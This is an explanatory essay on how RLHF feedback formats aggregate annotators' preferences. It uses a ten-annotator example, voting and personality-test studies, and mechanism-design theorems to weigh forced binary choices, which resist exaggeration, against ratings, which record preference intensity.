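# Binary pairwise comparisons as a defense against exaggerated preference intensity, and what they discard

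## Preference feedback, utilities and the Bradley–Terry model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write a rule that separates good outputs from bad ones, but people can usually say which of two they like better. For example, no one can write a rule for the right tone in a reply to someone in distress, or for the right length of an explanation. The annotators who make these judgments range from paid contractors to ordinary users who click on the better of two answers.

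Annotators disagree, so a developer who trains one model for all of them has to combine their judgments, and the format of the feedback affects whose preferences prevail. Ratings on a scale record how strongly each person feels, but they may also tempt people to exaggerate. Asking each person only to pick one of two responses leaves no room to exaggerate, but it gives each member of a minority with a great deal at stake no more weight than each member of a majority that hardly cares.

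### How human feedback trains a language model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic procedure into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model that can follow users' questions. Second, annotators judge responses, and the developer fits a reward model to their judgments. The reward model is usually a language model altered to output a single numerical score for any response to a prompt. Third, the language model generates responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

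Annotators judge only a small sample of responses. The reward model extends their judgments to responses that nobody has looked at, so any information lost between the annotators and the reward model is also missing from the rest of training.

OpenAI established this recipe for instruction-following models with InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how the company hired 40 contractors, had them rank model outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and trained a reward model to predict which output they would prefer. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the preferences used in training were mostly those of the contractors and OpenAI's own researchers, not "human values" in any broader sense.

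RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models on example answers and on problems, such as those in mathematics, where a program can check the result. Lambert assigns style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify to RLHF. Two sensible people comparing the same pair of responses can disagree about these.

### Utility, preference intensity and kinds of feedback

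A utility is a number for how good a response is for one person, on a scale where differences between numbers are meaningful. If an annotator's utilities for two responses are 6 and 5, the difference of 1 is the intensity of that annotator's preference. An annotator with utilities of 9 and 2 has a preference seven times as intense. Intensity matters when one improvement must be traded off against another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give the example of fixing a factual error on one prompt versus improving the style on another. An annotator may welcome both changes but care far more about one.

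Feedback is cardinal if it records how much better one response is than another. Examples include ratings from 1 to 5 and graded comparisons from "A much better" to "B much better". Whitfill and Slocum used money as the scale, collecting 25,000 judgments by eliciting what people would be willing to pay. Ordinal feedback records only which response is better. Its simplest form is the forced binary choice, in which the annotator must pick one of two responses and cannot declare a tie or add any other information.

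Annotators may give their preferences in a different format from the one used to train the reward model. In its early work, Anthropic collected relative preferences on an eight-point scale but reduced them to a binary signal before training. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book that almost everyone trains on pairs that record only a chosen and a rejected response, and keeps any ratings separately. For Llama 2, Meta tried to use the strength of preference by adding a margin to the training objective, so that a response rated 5 had to outscore one rated 2 by more than it had to outscore one rated 4. Lambert says in *Lecture 2* that Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

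To judge a feedback format, one also needs a measure of how good a response is for the whole group. Average utility is the utilitarian one. It is the mean of all annotators' utilities for a response:

average utility of A = (u₁(A) + u₂(A) + … + uₙ(A)) / n

Here n is the number of annotators and u₁(A) is the first annotator's utility for A. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (*Distortion of AI Alignment*, 2025) call high average utility a minimal requirement for a model that serves people with different preferences, and ask whether current training methods reliably meet it. The requirement is modest because the average can be high even when some people do badly.

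### Ten annotators and two responses

Suppose ten annotators judge responses A and B to the same prompt, with utilities on a scale from 0 to 10. Seven mildly prefer A, and the other three strongly prefer B.

| Annotators | Utility of A | Utility of B | Gap, per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 6 | 5 | 1 in favor of A |
| Three | 2 | 9 | 7 in favor of B |
| Total for all ten | 48 | 62 | |
| Average utility | 4.8 | 6.2 | |

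B has the higher average utility, although seven of the ten annotators prefer A. Moving from A to B, those seven lose 1 point each (7 in total) and the other three gain 7 points each (21 in total), for a net gain of 14.

Such numbers could arise if A is slightly more concise, which most people like, but also contains a phrase that three of the annotators find insulting.

### Whether utilities add up across people

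The totals in the table assume that a point means the same thing for every annotator. Suppose instead that a point from the three annotators who prefer B is worth only a quarter of a point from the seven who prefer A. The gain of 21 then shrinks to 5.25, which is less than the loss of 7, so A becomes the better response. If the three's points were worth a third as much as the seven's, the two responses would tie.

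The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states that a utilitarian needs units of utility to be comparable across people, though the zero points may differ. If one annotator adds 3 points to every score, the totals for options A and B both rise by 3 and their order stays the same. If an annotator instead multiplies every score by 3, that person's preferences count three times as much.

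Kenneth Arrow, whose 1951 impossibility theorem founded modern social choice theory (the study of how groups combine individual preferences), considered it meaningless to say that one person prefers A more than another person prefers B. The theorem shows that, with more than two options, no rule for combining individual rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that this impossibility remains even when each person's intensities are measured, as long as the scales cannot be compared between people. If their units are comparable, adding up utilities satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. So even a feedback format that measured all ten annotators' intensities perfectly would not settle the choice between A and B without some further basis for comparing their scales.

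A common fix is to anchor the scale at each person's own best and worst outcomes, as a 0 to 10 rating scale roughly does implicitly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the objection that some people's best outcomes demand more than others', so it is not obviously fair to equate a modest person's contentment with cheap food and the contentment of someone whom only caviar satisfies. In feedback on AI responses, it seems just as troubling that, at the opposite extreme, an annotator to whom no chatbot answer matters much can still use the full ten points.

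Philosophers disagree about whether utility can be compared between people. Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, argues that such comparisons are legitimate even in the theory of voting, where resistance to them is strong. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) examines the older claim that social choice requires comparisons of welfare, and defends a broad reading of it while granting that a narrow one is false. The dispute matters for choosing a feedback format, because someone who rejects comparability has no ground for calling B the better response and may reasonably treat the seven-to-three majority as the only relevant information. The objection that binary choices discard something valuable therefore requires at least rough comparability.

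### The Bradley–Terry model

A reward model outputs numbers, while most of its training data consist of bare choices. The bridge between the two is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In its original form, every item has a positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Writing each strength as the exponential of β times a utility, and dividing through by the strength of A, gives the form that matters here:

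P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

The model subtracts the annotator's utility for B from their utility for A and multiplies the gap by β. The logistic function, an S-shaped curve, then turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1 that the annotator chooses A. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a larger gap in favor of A brings the probability closer to 1 without reaching it. Adding the same amount to both utilities changes nothing, because only the gap enters the formula.

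The parameter β, the inverse temperature, sets how sharply choices follow utility gaps. At a high β the annotator almost always picks the response with the higher utility, and at a β near zero the choices are almost random. (Gölz and colleagues call the same parameter the temperature.) For the two kinds of annotator in the example, the formula gives these chances of picking the response they prefer:

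| β | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 7 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 97% |
| 1 | 73% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 88% | over 99.99% |

Under this model, the stronger an annotator's preference, the more consistently they make the same choice, so with enough choices one can use the formula to estimate utility gaps from choice frequencies. But the formula multiplies the gap by β, which means that an annotator with a gap of 2 and a β of 1 chooses exactly like one with a gap of 1 and a β of 2. A strong preference can therefore produce the same choices as a weaker one expressed with less noise.

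Developers fit reward models with the same formula, using the reward model's scores as the utilities and usually leaving out β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice. If the chosen response scores 1 point above the rejected one, the probability is 73% and the penalty is 0.31, compared with 27% and 1.31 if it scores 1 point below. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average penalty over the dataset.

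Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model a useful approximation, "not a law of nature", that worked in early RLHF and remained in use. Utility functions also depend on conditions that annotators tend to break. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a person whose preferences obey a few axioms acts as if maximizing the expected value of a single utility function. One axiom is transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Lambert argues that essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF, because people's preferences drift while they are labeling and change with the framing of the question. The utilities in the ten-annotator example are best read as a simplification that makes gains and losses countable.

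A second gap between model and practice is that the formula describes one person with one set of utilities, while standard RLHF fits a single set of scores to everybody's choices at once. Gölz and colleagues describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical" representative user. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that fitting one reward model to data from diverse people combines their preferences by a rule that is opaque or flawed. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) attribute the problem to researchers working almost exclusively on how to extend judgments to new outputs and mostly leaving aside how to combine the judgments of people who disagree.

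### What the developer has to find out

The developer in the example can't see the utilities in the table, only the annotators' feedback in whatever format they were free to use. Honest ratings would show that B is better, provided the ten annotators' scales are comparable. If each annotator instead picks the preferred response, A wins seven to three. But annotators may also care which response wins, and if the format lets them state how strong a preference is, they can exaggerate it. The developer therefore needs to know which feedback format makes it possible to find B, and whether annotators can abuse that format.

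## Checking whether averaged ratings will be exaggerated

Suppose the developer asks the ten annotators to rate A and B from 0 to 10 and keeps the response with the higher average. Each annotator then moves the difference between the two averages by a tenth of the gap between their own two ratings. Someone who honestly reports 6 for A and 5 for B moves it by 0.1 in A's favor, but could move it by a full point by reporting 10 and 0.

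A strategic annotator reports whatever moves the final result toward their own preference. If they want A to win, reporting 10 and 0 is never worse than reporting 6 and 5, and is sometimes better. This holds whatever the size of the true gap and whatever the other nine annotators report, so nobody has to guess the others' ratings before exaggerating.

The same incentive can exist even if the developer never computes an average. A reward model trained to predict individual ratings by minimizing squared error will tend to predict the mean rating where annotators disagree, because the mean minimizes the total squared error across their ratings.

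### The ten annotators exaggerate

The table below shows the total ratings when some of the ten annotators give 10 to the response they prefer and 0 to the other, while the rest report their true utilities.

| Who exaggerates | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 48 | 62 | B |
| The three who prefer B | 42 | 65 | B |
| Two of the seven who prefer A | 56 | 52 | A |
| All seven who prefer A | 76 | 27 | A |
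| All ten | 70 | 30 | A |

Two exaggerators among the seven are enough to reverse the honest result. Each of the seven can stretch a gap of 1 to 10, adding 9 points, while each of the three who prefer B already has a gap of 7 and can add only 3. The distortions do not cancel out when everyone exaggerates, because the people who care least have the most room to do it.

When all ten annotators exaggerate, the totals are the vote count, seven to three, multiplied by ten. The result is a majority vote that took more work to collect, and the developer can no longer see that three of the annotators had far more at stake. An actual majority vote between two responses would also hide this, but it would give nobody a reason to misreport. With averaged ratings, annotators who stay honest lose influence to those who exaggerate. If only the seven exaggerate, each of them counts for 10 points and each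 of the other three for 7, whereas a plain vote would have weighted all ten equally.

### What a median protects against

Conitzer and colleagues describe a slightly different temptation, which arises when people rate a single response and each wants its final score to be close to their own opinion. Suppose one evaluator thinks the response deserves a 3 and suspects that two others will give it a 6. Honest ratings would average 5. By reporting 0 instead, the evaluator lowers the average to 4, which is closer to 3. This only works if the evaluator guesses the other ratings well enough. If both of the others had given the response a 2, reporting 0 would have moved the average from about 2.3 to 1.3, further from 3.

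Taking the median, the middle rating when they are sorted, removes the incentive to exaggerate. If one annotator lowers their rating from 3 to 0 while the other two stay at 6, the median is still 6. An annotator below the median can change it only by reporting a number above it, which would move the result away from their true rating. The median is therefore strategyproof, meaning that no annotator can gain by misreporting. Conitzer and colleagues note that this holds as long as each person's only goal is to bring the median closer to their true rating.

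Annotators who compare two responses may well have another goal, which is to make one of them win. Suppose three annotators rate A at 9, 5 and 6, and B at 8, 7 and 3, respectively. The medians are 6 for A and 7 for B, so B wins. The first annotator prefers A and can make A win by cutting B's rating from 8 to 0, which lowers B's median to 3. This moves B's median further from the annotator's honest opinion of B, but that doesn't matter to someone who wants A to win.

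Elections can be just as fragile in constructed cases. In *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, Darlington (2018) describes elections that one candidate would win by 10 percentage points if everybody voted sincerely. Only 1% of voters need to vote strategically to overturn the result if the highest average rating wins, and 1.4% if the highest median wins. Darlington built these cases while arguing for a rival voting method, and they do not show how often such reversals would happen. But they suggest that using medians to choose between responses would give a developer little protection against exaggerated ratings.

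The median also discards most of the information about preference intensity that the ratings were supposed to add. When the ten annotators report honestly, A's median is 6 and B's is 5, so A wins even though B has the higher average utility. A would still win if the three who prefer B rated it 10, or even 1,000 on a wider scale. How far these ratings are above the median has no effect on it, whether they are exaggerated or sincere.

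### Large groups and finer scales

With three or more responses, a strategic annotator also has to decide how to rate the ones in the middle. Núñez and Laslier study this problem in *Preference intensity representation* (2014) for additive voting rules, which add up each option's points across all ballots and pick the option with the highest total. They call a ballot extremal if it is neither equivalent to abstaining nor a mixture of other available ballots. Rating three responses (10, 5, 0) is a mixture because it is the average of (10, 10, 0) and (10, 0, 0).

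They prove that two additive rules with the same extremal ballots, up to a rescaling, are strategically equivalent in large elections. A scale from 0 to 10 has the same extremal ballots as a yes-or-no question about each response, with tens in place of ones. Adding the nine grades in between would therefore not change the possible outcomes if voters are strategic.

The rough intuition is that in a large electorate, one ballot affects the result only when two options nearly tie, which is rare. Its chance of changing the result then grows in proportion to the gap between the scores it gives them. So if it is worth giving the middle response one extra point, it is also worth giving it every further point up to ten.

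The result does not hold for small electorates. To see why, imagine a strategic annotator who prefers A to B and B to C, and who shares the decision with two other people. The other two's combined ratings might be 12 for A, 15 for B and 0 for C, or they might be 0, 12 and 16. Rating the three responses 10, 5 and 0 gets the best available result either way:

- If the others' totals are 12, 15 and 0, A wins by 22 to 20. Had the annotator given B a 10, B would have won by 25 to 22.
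- If the others' totals are 0, 12 and 16, B beats C by 17 to 16. Had the annotator given B a 0, C would have won by 16 to 12.

So a moderate rating can be the best strategy in a small group, but a finer scale may still achieve little. Núñez and Laslier's earlier working paper, *Overstating*, reports that adding grades does not significantly change the set of possible winners, even with few voters.

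Annotation projects often have only a few annotators per response, so the theorem may not apply to them. But when there are just two responses to compare, the incentive to report 10 and 0 is the same for any number of annotators.

### How voters use grading scales

Most French voters who tried a grading scale used more than its two ends, although in theory strategic voters would use only the ends. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020) ran an experiment during the first round of the 2017 presidential election, described in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*. They invited people who had just cast their official vote to grade the eleven candidates on an experimental ballot, with the grading scale assigned at random. In the town of Hérouville-Saint-Clair, they collected 350 usable ballots with four grades (0 to 3) and 311 with six (0 to 5).

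On 11.7% of the four-grade ballots and 4.5% of the six-grade ballots, voters used only the highest and lowest grades. Voters lose nothing by honestly grading a candidate who has no chance of winning, so the five major candidates are a better test. For those five alone, the shares rise to 18% and 8.7%, still a small minority.

Many voters did not use the full range of grades. On the four-grade ballot 84% used both ends of the scale, but on the six-grade ballot only 65% did, and most of the rest gave nobody the top grade. A voter whose grades run from 0 to 3 on a 0-to-5 scale has three-fifths of the possible influence on the contest between their favorite and least favorite candidates. Baujard and colleagues consider this a defect of long scales, because it gives otherwise equal voters unequal weight. Averaged ratings of AI responses have the same problem, even when no rater is being strategic.

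These results are weaker evidence about what people do when exaggerating would benefit them. The experimental ballots elected nobody, and Baujard and colleagues expect more strategic voting if a country adopted the method, since parties and the media would then discuss how to use it. The experiment does make it unlikely that people exaggerate automatically whenever they see a scale.

The choice of numbers also affects the grades. *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar experiment with 2,340 voters at the 2012 presidential election. Voters using the grades 0, 1 and 2 gave an average of 0.56. Voters using −1, 0 and 1 gave an average of 0.82, after adding one point to make the scales match. Part of the difference arises because a blank counted as 0, which is the lowest grade on the first scale and the middle grade on the second.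 But the experiment at the 2017 election counted blanks as the lowest grade on every scale, and minor candidates still did better when the scale included a negative number. Voters seem reluctant to give a negative grade to someone they have nothing against.

Voters also made more errors with a very fine scale. In 2012, each voter graded the candidates and marked which ones they approved of. Among those grading from 0 to 20, 8.9% contradicted themselves by approving of one candidate but not of another they had graded higher, compared with fewer than 4% of those using three grades.

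### How much people fake when they have a motive

Job applicants have a reason to exaggerate, and psychologists have measured how much they do it on personality tests. The usual test asks people to rate statements such as "I plan ahead" on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A forced-choice test instead makes them choose between several statements or rank them. The standard measure of faking is Cohen's d, the number of standard deviations by which the average score in the motivated condition exceeds the average in the honest condition.

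Cao and Drasgow's meta-analysis, *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (2019), compared forced-choice scores in low-stakes and high-stakes situations and found an overall inflation of 0.06. This is probably too low. Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, point out that a single study of over 120,000 people dominates the result. Its low-stakes group took the test alongside measures used in a real selection process, and nobody told them that the test was only for research. If both groups were trying to impress, their scores would be similar even on a test that is easy to fake.

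Martínez and Salgado's own analysis of 82 samples still found forced-choice tests fairly resistant to faking. Among real job applicants, four of the five main personality traits showed no meaningful inflation, while conscientiousness rose by 0.35. But the results depended heavily on the test's design. Some forced-choice tests make each person's trait scores add up to a fixed total. In experiments where the same people answered honestly and then faked, conscientiousness rose by 1.08 on these tests, compared with 0.51 on ordinary rating scales. The 1.08 figure is based on only 366 people.

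*Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) makes a fairer comparison by restricting its meta-analysis to studies that used matched tests in both formats. Faking raised scores by 0.75 on rating scales and by 0.41 on forced-choice tests. For traits especially desirable in the situation, the increases were 0.99 and 0.61.

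Wetzel, Frick and Brown (2020), in *Does multidimensional forced-choice prevent faking?*, randomly assigned 1,867 people in Germany either to rate statements on a four-point scale or to rank them in groups of three. Everyone answered honestly at first, and later answered again while imagining that they were applying to a master's program in psychology. Faking was greater on the rating scale for all five traits. Conscientiousness scores rose by 1.62 on the rating scale, by 0.63 when some of the groups of three included a statement that was more flattering than the other two, and by 0.47 when the statements in every group were about equally flattering.

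A forced choice between two AI responses offers a different kind of protection. A test taker who has to rank equally flattering statements has trouble working out which answer will impress, but an annotator who wants A to win knows to pick A, and that choice is honest. The forced choice only prevents the annotator from claiming that A is much better.

The personality studies are therefore better evidence about rating scales than about binary choices. They show that people with a motive inflate their ratings, and by a lot if an experimenter asks them to. Real applicants inflate theirs less. Wetzel and colleagues cite a 2006 meta-analysis by Birkeland and colleagues in which inflation on rating scales ranged from 0.11 for extraversion to 0.45 for conscientiousness. But applicants are trying to look good, which is not quite the same as trying to outweigh other raters.

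### Signs that a project is exposed

None of these experiments involved AI annotators. Conitzer and colleagues discuss strategic feedback in RLHF as a possibility but report no actual case. A developer who plans to average ratings has to judge the risk from the project's circumstances and data.

The most important thing to check is whether annotators have a stake in the outcome. A contractor who rates the tone of customer service replies and will never use the model has little to gain from exaggerating. Members of a religious group rating descriptions of their faith, or party activists rating answers about an election, are more tempted to exaggerate because the model's answers will affect them.

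Annotators also need some idea of how the developer will use their ratings. Conitzer and colleagues note that people may have less incentive to manipulate a rule if they don't know which rule it is or what others prefer. They warn against relying on this ignorance, comparing it to computer security through obscurity. Relying on it would be especially unwise with only two responses, because an annotator who suspects that higher ratings help a response already knows enough to exaggerate.

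Exaggeration is more rewarding when each item has few raters. If one of three raters shifts a rating by 3 points, the average moves by 1 point, but with a hundred raters it moves by only 0.03. This is consistent with Núñez and Laslier's theorem, which describes the best ballot for a strategic voter in a large election but does not address whether anyone would bother to work it out.

Scores clustered at both ends of the scale, with few in between, may indicate exaggeration, but honest people can produce the same pattern. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon describe a sincere voter who gives the top grade to the best candidate available, the bottom grade to the worst, and spaces out the rest according to how much they like them. An annotator who rated only two responses this way would give them 10 and 0 however small the difference, just as a strategic annotator would. Showing annotators fixed examples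 of a very good and a very bad response should reduce this effect, because they can anchor the scale to those examples instead.

Strong feelings also push ratings to the ends of the scale. Of the voters in Hérouville who did not approve of the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen, only 7% gave her a grade between the two ends. For the centrist Emmanuel Macron, the share was at least 40%. A cluster of extreme ratings on a divisive topic may therefore be sincere.

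A small experiment could distinguish these explanations better than the scores alone. The developer could tell a random half of the annotators that their ratings will help decide how the model behaves, and the other half that their ratings are only for research. Sincere habits and strong feelings should be equally common in both halves. If scores at the ends of the scale are clearly more frequent among those who believe their ratings count, some of them are probably exaggerating.

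## Replacing ratings with a single forced choice

Suppose the developer drops the ratings, asks each of the ten annotators to pick A or B, and keeps the response with more votes, tossing a coin if the vote is five to five. Consider an annotator who prefers A:

- If six or more of the other nine vote for A, or three or fewer do, this annotator's vote can't change the result.
- If five of them vote for A, a vote for A makes it win six to four, while a vote for B leads to a coin toss.
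- If four of them vote for A, a vote for A leads to a coin toss, while a vote for B makes B win.

For someone who prefers A, voting for A is therefore never worse than voting for B, and sometimes better. The reverse holds for anyone who prefers B. Nobody has to guess how the others will vote, and the size of the utility gap makes no difference.

Annotators also can't exaggerate, because each can add only one vote. Coordinating doesn't help either, because any votes that A's supporters switch to B only hurt A.

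### Conditions for the protection

The argument depends on how the developer runs the vote and on what the annotators want.

- There are only two responses. With three or more, people may have reason to abandon a favorite that can't win.
- Each person votes once. Conitzer and colleagues note that in online votes people may benefit from taking part under several accounts. Someone with three accounts has three votes, which is as good as tripling a rating. Letting annotators judge the same pair as often as they like would have the same effect.
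- The vote affects only this pair. A reward model fitted to nothing but these ten choices would score A about 0.85 above B (the natural logarithm of 7/3), so it would favor the same response as the majority. But a reward model trained on many pairs also uses these choices to score other responses, and an annotator who cares about those may have a reason to vote insincerely here.
- The annotators disagree about what they like. If they instead share the goal of finding the factually correct answer, an annotator with poor information can sometimes help the group by not voting for their own best guess.

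Even if all four conditions hold, annotators have little reason to be careful. A single vote rarely decides the result, so an annotator who clicks at random loses almost nothing. The forced choice prevents exaggeration, but the developer still needs other checks against carelessness.

### Why a better interface would not help

The drawback is that A wins seven to three even though B has the higher average utility, because a gap of 7 counts the same as a gap of 1.

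No interface can fix this if there are two options, a single decision and no payments, and the developer wants honesty to be every annotator's best policy. Adding a third button, such as "B is much better", would therefore not solve the problem.

To see why, take any rule that turns the annotators' reports into a probability p that A wins. An annotator's expected utility is then:

expected utility = u(B) + p × (u(A) − u(B))

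For anyone who prefers A, the gap u(A) − u(B) is positive, so a higher p is always better. A person with a gap of 7 gains seven times as much from each increase in p as a person with a gap of 1, but both want p to be as high as possible.

Suppose the other nine reports are fixed, and that reporting a gap of 1 gives A a 60% chance of winning while reporting a gap of 7 gives it 80%. An annotator with a true gap of 1 would then report 7 and gain 0.2 points of expected utility. If the milder report instead gave A the higher chance, an annotator with a true gap of 7 would report 1. The only way to remove both incentives is to give every report in favor of A the same effect.

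Schmitz and Tröger extend this step to the whole group in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, a 2010 manuscript published in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2012. Changing the annotators' reported intensities one person at a time never changes the probability that A wins, so that probability can depend only on who prefers which response. If the rule also treats all annotators alike, only the number who prefer A matters. A truthful rule of this kind for ten annotators therefore consists of eleven probabilities that A wins, one for each number of supporters from zero to ten. The probability can never fall as support for A rises, because otherwise some of A's supporters would do better by voting for B.

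The developer could choose these numbers so that B wins when seven of the ten annotators prefer A, for a net gain of 14 points. But a truthful rule has to treat this pair the same as one where the seven had gaps of 7 and the three had gaps of 1, so B would win there too, losing 49 points and gaining only 3.

Darlington (2017), in *Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential*, reaches the same conclusion informally. If voters know that some ways of supporting a candidate carry more weight than others, they will all use the one that carries the most. Darlington does not regard the loss of intensity as a cost. In one of his examples, 98 voters rate A one point above B on a scale from 0 to 99, while one voter gives A 0 and B 99. B wins by a single point, which he finds unacceptable. But if the ratings are honest and the scales comparable, B has the higher average utility. The example is therefore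 a strong objection to trusting ratings, but it counts against average utility as a goal only for readers who already doubt that one person's interests should ever outweigh those of 98 others.

The proof has limits. If people must pay to report a strong preference, or use up points from a fixed budget that covers many decisions, those with mild preferences may no longer want to copy a strong report. With at least three options, people who agree on the best one may still disagree about which gamble they would accept. *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules* (Kim, 2013) shows that a rule using intensities can then outperform every rule based on rankings alone.

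### When honesty is best only on average

So far, a truthful rule has meant one under which honesty is best whatever others report. Economists also study a weaker requirement, Bayesian incentive compatibility, under which honesty need only be best on average for someone who knows how likely the different preferences are and expects everyone else to be honest.

Under this requirement, intensity can affect individual results. Schmitz and Tröger give an example with two people, each equally likely to prefer A by 2, A by 1, B by 1 or B by 2. If both prefer B, B wins. If they disagree with equal intensity, a coin toss decides. In all other cases, A wins. Someone who prefers B by 1 and reports it truthfully gets a coin toss if the other person prefers A by 1. If they exaggerate and report 2, they get a coin toss if the other person prefers A by 2. The other person is equally likely to prefer A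 by 1 or by 2, so B's chance of winning is 5/8 with either report and there is no reason to lie.

Schmitz and Tröger prove that this balance is unavoidable if people's preferences are statistically independent. Reporting a stronger preference may change the cases in which a person wins, but it can't change how often they win overall.

Independence is a strong assumption for annotators, who may share a culture or react to the same offensive phrase. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, allow preferences to be correlated in almost any way. They call a rule efficient if no other rule would raise one person's expected utility without lowering someone else's. They show that the efficient rules are exactly those that maximize a weighted sum of utilities. Unless one person has all the weight, someone has a positive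 weight of no more than half. That person gains by reporting the highest possible utility for their best option and the lowest for their worst. So even under the weaker requirement, only a dictatorship is fully efficient and gives no one a reason to lie. Any other format that removes the incentive to lie loses some utility, so the practical aim is to find the one that loses least.

### When majority rule is the best truthful rule

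Majority rule is often the best available option. Schmitz and Tröger compare all truthful rules that treat everyone alike, assuming that no annotator is predictably different from the others and that each response is equally likely to be preferred with any given intensity. They compare the rules by expected utility before anyone knows their own preferences, which for a developer roughly means the average over many pairs.

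If preferences are also independent, majority rule has the highest expected utility, because being in the minority on a pair is then unrelated to how strongly a person feels. Averaged over many pairs, each person in a group of seven feels as strongly as each person in a group of three, so the seven have more at stake in total. With independent preferences, majority rule remains best even if honesty only has to be the best strategy on average.

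The result for fully truthful rules also covers affiliation, a kind of positive correlation. Roughly, affiliation means that the more one annotator likes a response, the more likely the others are to like it too. An obvious mistake in a response might produce this pattern, because it would lower nearly everyone's opinion of the response.

Majority rule can fail if minorities tend to care more. In a counterexample with three people, most disagreements are between one person with a gap of 3 and two people with gaps of 1. The minority's choice is then better by a third of a point per person. But a truthful rule that treats the two options alike cannot let the minority win, because people could then help an option by voting against it. The best such rule tosses a coin unless all three agree, which captures half of the possible gain. For the ten annotators, a coin toss would give an expected average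 utility of 5.5, halfway between A's 4.8 and B's 6.2.

If honesty only has to be best on average, a rule that lets the minority win every two-to-one split and lets a unanimous choice stand does better in this example. People are honest under this rule only because they expect the other two to agree with each other more often than not. Someone who expected the others to disagree would vote against their own favorite. Schmitz and Tröger call such a rule "rather fragile", and it would be a poor choice for an annotation project whose participants know little about each other.

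### Using stakes that the developer already knows

A truthful rule can't use the intensities that annotators report, but it can use what the developer knows about the annotators beforehand. Suppose the developer has the same expectations about each of the ten annotators, and their preferences are independent. Those who prefer A gain 1 point from it on average, while those who prefer B gain 7. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, restate a result that gives the best threshold in such cases. A should win only if its share of the votes exceeds 7/(1 + 7), or 87.5%. With ten annotators, A needs nine votes, so it loses with seven. Annotators can't change the threshold by exaggerating because it is fixed before they vote.

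The developer may instead know that some annotators generally have more at stake than others. *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules* (Azrieli and Kim, 2014) drops the assumption that everyone is alike but keeps independence and the ban on payments. The incentive-compatible rule with the highest expected total utility is then a weighted majority vote, in which each person's weight reflects how much they can expect to gain when their favorite wins.

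*The Price of “One Person, One Vote”* (Azrieli, 2015) derives the weights. Each person's weight is their average gap when they prefer A plus their average gap when they prefer B. If the three annotators who prefer B have average gaps of 7 in both directions, and the other seven have average gaps of 1, each of the three gets a weight of 14 and each of the seven gets a weight of 2. B then wins by 42 to 14, and voting for one's favorite is still never worse than voting against it.

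Each weight applies to an annotator rather than to an opinion, so the three would still count seven times as much as the others on a pair they hardly cared about. If the developer based the weights on annotators' answers to a background question, such as their religion, annotators might start lying about that instead.

Equal votes may also be worth something in themselves. Azrieli's paper measures the share of expected utility lost by giving everyone the same weight. When people are equally likely to favor A, and each has as much at stake when favoring A as when favoring the alternative, this share rises as stakes become more unequal between people and falls as landslides become more likely. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether the democratic norm of equal votes should apply to AI feedback, since some evaluators may, for instance, be more experienced than others.

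Azrieli, Jain and Kim study rules that must treat everyone alike even though people's stakes are known to differ. With three or more people, using reported intensities can then help, provided honesty only has to be the best strategy on average. In their example, two people each stand to gain 10 or lose 100 from a reform, and a third stands to gain or lose 1. The best rule that counts only votes requires unanimity and yields an expected total gain of about 2.6. A rule that uses reported intensities also adopts the reform when the first two gain 10 and the third loses 1, which raises the expected total to 5.

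To keep everyone honest, however, this rule must also adopt the reform if all three people report a loss of 100, though honest people would almost never all report this. Azrieli and colleagues acknowledge that such rules depend delicately on everyone knowing the distribution of preferences, and that the rules would not meet a requirement that honesty be best whatever others do. A developer could hardly expect annotators to know this distribution, so the simple forced choice is more realistic.

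### Why AI training adopted comparisons

The developers of RLHF chose comparisons for reasons other than preventing exaggeration. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human judgments of pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. Contractors usually took three to five seconds per pair. The paper's main reason for using comparisons is that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially when judging how a robot moved.

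"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tests whether comparisons or scores work better for learning, using feedback computed from each task's true reward. On the robotics tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better. No people took part in this experiment, so it doesn't show how easily they can give either kind of feedback.

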